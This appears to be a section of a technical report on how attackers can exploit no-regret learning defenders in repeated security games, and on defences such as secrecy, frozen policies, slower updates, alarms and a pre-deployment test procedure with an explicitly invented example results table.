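| Blum–Mansour | One attacker can't lastingly beat the Stackelberg value in a matrix game | Own payoffs | One sub-learner per action, slower learning | No, theorems and small simulations |
| Low profile swap regret | The same in Bayesian and sequential games | Own payoffs and the attacker's strategy after each round | An optimization problem every round, hard to audit | No, theorems only |
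| Jointly safe rules | An attacker facing several learners gains nothing by varying its strategy | The attacker's actions and all learners' payoffs | A Nash equilibrium every round | No, theorems only |
| Minimax-Q | Approaches the safe policy in a zero-sum stochastic game | Own payoffs and the attacker's actions | A linear program every round, lower gains against weak opponents | No, a small game with tables |
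| Fictitious play or regret matching with punishment | Deviating gains nothing if the punishment is harsh enough | Both sides' actions and payoffs | Permanent punishment after a deviation | No, theorems and small matrix games |
| Other Pareto-optimal rules | No other rule is as good against every attacker and lastingly better against one | Own payoffs and the attacker's strategy after each round | May leave room for manipulation | No, theorems only |
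| Zhao's bidding rule | The seller's average revenue can't lastingly exceed Myerson's | Own value distribution, the auction format and all bids | Works only in single-item auctions, and all bidders must use it | No, theorems only |

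## Secrecy, frozen updates and testing before deployment

Hiding information from attackers and letting the defender update less are simpler options for a company that can't replace its defender's update rule.

### Hiding the payoffs

In a general-sum game, the attacker may not know what a break-in costs the company. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that this ignorance can protect the learner. They constructed two games in which the attacker's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. For every plan the attacker might follow, some no-regret learner keeps the attacker's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games, because the attacker can't learn the learner's payoffs accurately enough.

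In the theorem, though, the learner is chosen after the attacker's plan is known. A real defender runs one learning rule, and the attacker plans around it. An attacker who knows roughly how that rule works can infer the defender's payoffs from its reactions.

Suppose the defender uses multiplicative weights with full feedback and η = 0.1 in the game with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1. The attacker can see the defender's probabilities, which start at 50/50. An attack on the database multiplies the odds of guarding it by e^0.3, which raises the probability to 57%. An attack on the web server then divides the odds by e^0.1, which lowers the probability to 55%. From the exponents 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker can infer that the company loses three times as much from a break-in at the database. The company is therefore indifferent between guarding the two when the attacker hits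 the database a quarter of the time, and the attacker needs that figure to find its Stackelberg strategy. Keeping η secret wouldn't have helped, because the attacker needs only the ratio of the exponents.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for mirror ascent, a family of update rules that includes multiplicative weights, when the attacker knows the step sizes and the regularizer. If each side has only two actions, the attacker needs to know neither, as long as every update improves the learner's payoff against the attacker's latest mix. The attacker plays a mix, sees which way the learner moves, and halves the range that can contain the mix that makes the learner indifferent between its two actions. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point. It is an open question whether such a search works when the learner has three or more actions.

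The defender could hide its payoffs by adding random noise to its updates. The attacker can then repeat each attack and average the reactions, though ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rounds. But noise of a fixed size doesn't change how fast the attacker's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows. To be sure of the right response, the attacker has to stay some margin d away from the point where the defender is indifferent, and so loses about dT over T rounds. A defender with regret of order √T can still give the wrong response in about √T/d rounds. These two losses balance at d = T^(−1/4), for a total shortfall of order T^(3/4), or about 0.03 units per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants. Learning the payoffs through noise adds only about T^(2/3), which grows more slowly.

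In this model, the attacker sees the learner's probabilities. An intruder who sees only which server the company guarded each day would need about 180 observations to tell 57% from 50%, and the probability would keep changing during that time. The defender therefore delays the attacker more by hiding its actions than by hiding its step size.

### Learners that are slow to test

An attacker can also find its Stackelberg strategy by trying different mixed strategies and waiting for the learner to respond to each. Brown and colleagues construct games, described earlier, where this takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner but only polynomially many against any learner with low swap regret.

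In these games, the learner has a best response to each attacker action, and one of these action-response pairs is the Stackelberg outcome. The learner also has safe actions, which hedge between several attacker actions and give the attacker a payoff of zero. A mean-based learner keeps playing safe actions until one attacker action dominates its whole history. Suppose the first test takes 10 rounds and each later test must last as long as all the play before it. Twenty tests would then take more than 5 million rounds. Against a learner that uses only the last 100 rounds, they would take about 2,000.

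Brown and colleagues also prove that a polynomial number of rounds is enough against learners with low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of the game. Online gradient descent, a common no-regret rule, has this property. The proof covers games in which any response that is optimal against at least one of the attacker's mixed strategies is optimal against a reasonably large share of them.

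An attacker with a copy of the learner avoids the delay, because it can restart the copy before each test. Twenty tests of 10 rounds then take 200 simulated rounds. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a good simulator reduces the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial, even counting the rounds played against the simulator. The simulator must itself be a no-regret learner, and the strategy it suggests must earn nearly the Stackelberg value against the real learner.

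Information helps an attacker much less when it may be wrong. Handina and colleagues show that in some games, checking a suggested strategy takes as many rounds as finding one without help. If the learner's regret is low only over windows of at least 100 rounds and each side has ten actions, the check takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. With two actions per player, the attacker can easily check by playing slightly to either side of the predicted point of indifference and seeing whether the learner's response changes.

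### Hiding the rule or the learner's state

An attacker with a list of candidate update rules can often work out which one the defender uses. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* sketches a method for deterministic rules that depend only on how often the attacker took each action in the last m rounds. The attacker plays m actions for which at least two candidates give different responses, then eliminates every candidate that doesn't match the defender's actual response. With ten candidates and m = 5, this takes at most about 50 rounds. Randomized rules take longer to identify, because a single response rarely rules out a candidate, but the bandit method described earlier works against them too.

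An attacker may be able to exploit a learner without seeing it play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a plan that exploits the mix of actions a learner settles into when its step size η shrinks over time. The attacker plays its max-min strategy but shifts slightly towards an action that does well against that mix. Each round's shift is proportional to the growth in 1/η that round. This pushes the learner's totals steadily in one direction, but the falling step size offsets the push, so the learner's behaviour hardly changes. The attacker needs to know the step-size schedule and the learner's average mix, but doesn't have to observe the learner's noise or know how long the game will last.

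The gain from this plan can be small. In the game with the database and the web server, with a step size of 1/√t in round t, the plan adds about 6 units over 10,000 days to the 7,500 the attacker can secure anyway.

Secrecy therefore mainly delays an attacker. The delay can be long if the attacker doesn't know the payoffs, has no copy of the defender and has to test on the live system. Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who can buy the same product, and it doesn't help against the alternating attack on matching pennies, which requires no knowledge of the learner's settings.

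The defender must keep each day's random choice secret. At its safe mix, the company guards the database 75% of the time and loses an average of 0.75 units per day. An attacker who learns each morning which server is guarded will always hit the other one, gaining 1 unit on 75% of days and 3 units on the rest. That averages 1.5 units per day, twice the game value. The company should therefore protect the day's assignment and its random number generator before protecting the update formula.

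### Freezing the policy

A frozen defender can't be manipulated through its updates, but it keeps what it has already learned, including anything it learned from an attacker's manipulation. In the same game, 30 days of attacks on the web server reduce a multiplicative-weights defender with η = 0.1 to guarding the database about 5% of the time. If the company freezes the defender at that point, the attacker can gain about 2.85 units per day by attacking the database until the policy changes.

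Freezing a policy is safer when the policy is close to equilibrium. One way to find such a policy is to train the defender in a simulator against an attacker that also keeps adapting. Hammar and Stadler (2023) did this in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* for a zero-sum game about timing. The attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion. The defender decides when to use each of seven countermeasures, which range from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic. The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts, while the attacker knows both that count and the defender's past actions.

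In each training iteration, both sides learn a best response to the other's current strategy. Each then adopts a random mix of all the best responses it has learned so far. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under conditions their measurements roughly support, one best response for the defender is to act when the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold that depends on how many countermeasures are left. The defender therefore only has to learn seven numbers.

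The simulator was built from alerts measured over 23,000 time steps of 30 seconds in an emulated network of 31 devices. Training took about five hours per run and converged after about 100 iterations. As the attacker adapted, the trained defender's reward rose, while the rewards of two fixed rules fell. The average intrusion lasted two time steps against the trained defender and three against a fixed rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. The other fixed rule reacted to every alert and kept intrusion length close to zero, but it did so by using up its countermeasures before the intrusion began, which also blocked most of the company's clients. Intrusion length is therefore a poor measure of a defence unless the test also counts the harm to ordinary users.

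The results are averages over four training runs. Hammar and Stadler didn't try the policy on a live network, for safety reasons. The simulated attacker optimized only its timing and drew its commands at random from a fixed list. It also treated the defender's current strategy as fixed each time it looked for a best response, so it never tried to influence what the defender learned next. Such an attacker is suitable for training a policy that will be frozen, but testing against it reveals little about how the defender would fare if it kept learning after deployment.

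A defender's own estimates are not enough to show that it is ready to be frozen. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, trained Q-learners to play Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal board, in a scenario with about a billion states. They had to stop training after the learners had visited only a small fraction of those states. An opponent can move the game into states that the learner never explored, where its estimates are unreliable. The red side's policy scored below its predicted value against some of 16 hand-written opponents.

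Anderson and colleagues then added these 16 opponents to the training games. They trained until the games reached no new states and the estimates stopped changing, which took about 500,000 games, or roughly 20 minutes. The new policy scored at least its predicted value against all 16. The guarantee covers only those opponents, so an assessor still needs to train a new attacker against the finished policy.

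Experiments by Potteiger and colleagues showed that even a good frozen policy becomes outdated, so the company has to retrain it when its network or the attackers' tools change. If the retraining uses logs of real attacks, attackers can still influence the defender, but more slowly.

### Batching and slowing updates

Many systems collect experience for a while and then update on all of it at once, which can make them easier to manipulate. In matching pennies, a multiplicative-weights defender with η = 0.1 that updates every round loses about 0.05 points per round to an attacker who alternates.

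Now suppose the defender updates only every ten rounds, using the sum of the ten payoffs. The attacker plays heads ten times while the defender is at 50/50, then tails ten times. In the second batch, the defender plays heads 88% of the time and loses 0.76 points per round. Its average loss over both batches is 0.38 points per round, more than seven times its loss without batching.

If the defender uses the average of the ten payoffs instead of the sum, its loss returns to 0.05 per round, but it takes ten times as long to respond to a real change. A defender that updates every round with η = 0.01 responds just as quickly and loses only 0.005 per round. Small, frequent updates are therefore better against this attack. The main advantage of batching is that it gives staff time to inspect an update before it takes effect.

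As the section on zero-sum games showed, though, a smaller step size also leaves the defender in a bad policy for longer.

### Alarms and trusted data

An alarm for cyclic behaviour is another plausible precaution, but a company should test it on its own system before relying on it. Strict alternation between heads and tails is easy to spot, but the attacker can avoid a repeating sequence by tossing a coin before each pair of rounds to decide which to play first. Either order earns the attacker the same amount when the learner starts from 50/50.

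An alarm could instead count how often the two moves in a pair are the same. They match half the time under random play and never under the attack, so random play would produce 20 pairs without a match only about once in a million times. The attacker could respond by adding some random pairs, but this would reduce its gain. In the game with Top and Bottom, the attacker switches only once, so an alarm for cycles would miss the attack.

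The other precaution is to test each update on a stored set of attacks that no outsider could have influenced, and to reject updates that make the defender worse. The choice of test matters a lot. Suppose a quarter of the stored attacks hit the database and the rest hit the web server, as in the attacker's max-min strategy. A defender that guards the database with probability q has an average loss of

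0.25 × 3(1 − q) + 0.75 × q = 0.75,

whatever q is. The test would therefore accept a defender that guards the database only 5% of the time. Checking each type of attack separately would reveal the problem, because this defender loses 2.85 units to every attack on the database. The company should therefore judge updates by the worst attack, and treat the average over past attacks as secondary.

### A test procedure

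Before deployment, an assessor can measure how much an attacker gains by exploiting how the defender learns. The assessor should assume that the attacker knows the update rule, because the rule may not stay secret.

1. Define the game, what the attacker can do, and how long the defender will operate. Calculate the benchmark, which is the game value in a zero-sum game and the Stackelberg value otherwise. In a general-sum game, also record the defender's own loss.
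2. Run the defender against an ordinary learning program.
3. Freeze a copy of the defender and find the best response to it.
4. Run the live defender against a greedy attacker that knows the learner state.
5. Run it against an attacker that also plans for the effect of its moves on later updates. Use exact planning if the game is small enough and a trained attacker if it isn't.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with different step sizes, temperatures and horizons.

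In a large game, the assessor may only be able to estimate the benchmark. To judge the estimate, the assessor can use Hammar and Stadler's measure of convergence, which compares what an attacker earns by best responding to the trained defender with what the trained attacker earns when the defender best responds to it. If the best responses are exact, the game value lies between these two numbers. If the numbers are 0.1 units apart, a measured surplus of 0.05 could come from an error in the benchmark.

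The assessor should also check the planner on a game with a known answer. In Guo and Mu's example, a greedy attacker averages 0.642 per round and the best plan averages 0.667, so a planner that stays at 0.642 is too weak. Running the planner against a frozen equilibrium policy is also useful. If the planner earns a clear surplus there, either the benchmark or the policy is wrong.

Chance can hide a small surplus. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, luck typically moves the total by about 100 points up or down, while alternation earns only 50 points at η = 0.01. Averaging four runs would give a standard error of 50 points, and averaging 400 would reduce it to 5. The assessor can remove much of this noise by scoring each round with the expected payoff, calculated from both sides' probabilities.

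The numbers in the next table are invented to show how to read the results. They are the attacker's surplus above the game value per 1,000 rounds of a zero-sum game, with 95% confidence intervals from 200 runs. The baseline test lasts 10,000 rounds.

| Attacker (invented results) | Baseline | Step size ÷ 10 | Temperature × 2 | Horizon × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −40 ± 6 | −25 ± 6 | 150 ± 6 | −10 ± 2 |
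| Best response, against the frozen copy | 90 ± 4 | 95 ± 4 | 210 ± 4 | 90 ± 1 |
| Greedy attacker | 30 ± 5 | 45 ± 5 | 190 ± 5 | 30 ± 2 |
| Planned attacker | 110 ± 6 | 70 ± 6 | 205 ± 6 | 160 ± 2 |

In the baseline test, the planner earns 80 units more than the greedy attacker, so most of its surplus comes from looking ahead. Freezing this defender would reduce the loss only from 110 to 90. The frozen copy is itself far from safe, so the company would need a better policy to freeze.

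Doubling the temperature cuts the planner's lead over the greedy attacker from 80 to 15 but nearly doubles the defender's loss, so the higher temperature is the worse setting.

With the longer horizon, the planner's surplus rises from 110 to 160 per 1,000 rounds. The baseline test was therefore too short for the best attack to become worthwhile, and the assessor should extend it until the surplus stops rising. The smaller step size looks best, with a surplus of 70, but it also needs a longer test because a slow learner takes longer to manipulate.

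Several signs suggest that a test is misleading:

- The planner never beats the greedy attacker, or it keeps improving with more training. It is probably too weak to show the full risk.
- The test compares the attacker's payoff with zero or with the defender's payoff. In the game with the database and the web server, an attacker who earns 0.8 units per day has a surplus of only 0.05.
- The surplus per round is still rising at the end of the test, or the planner discounts later rounds so heavily that it ignores them.
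- Every run starts from the defender's initial values. After months of operation, the defender may be in a state that is much easier to exploit.
- The company changed the defender after the test and reran only the old attackers. KataGo's repaired networks would mostly have passed such a test.
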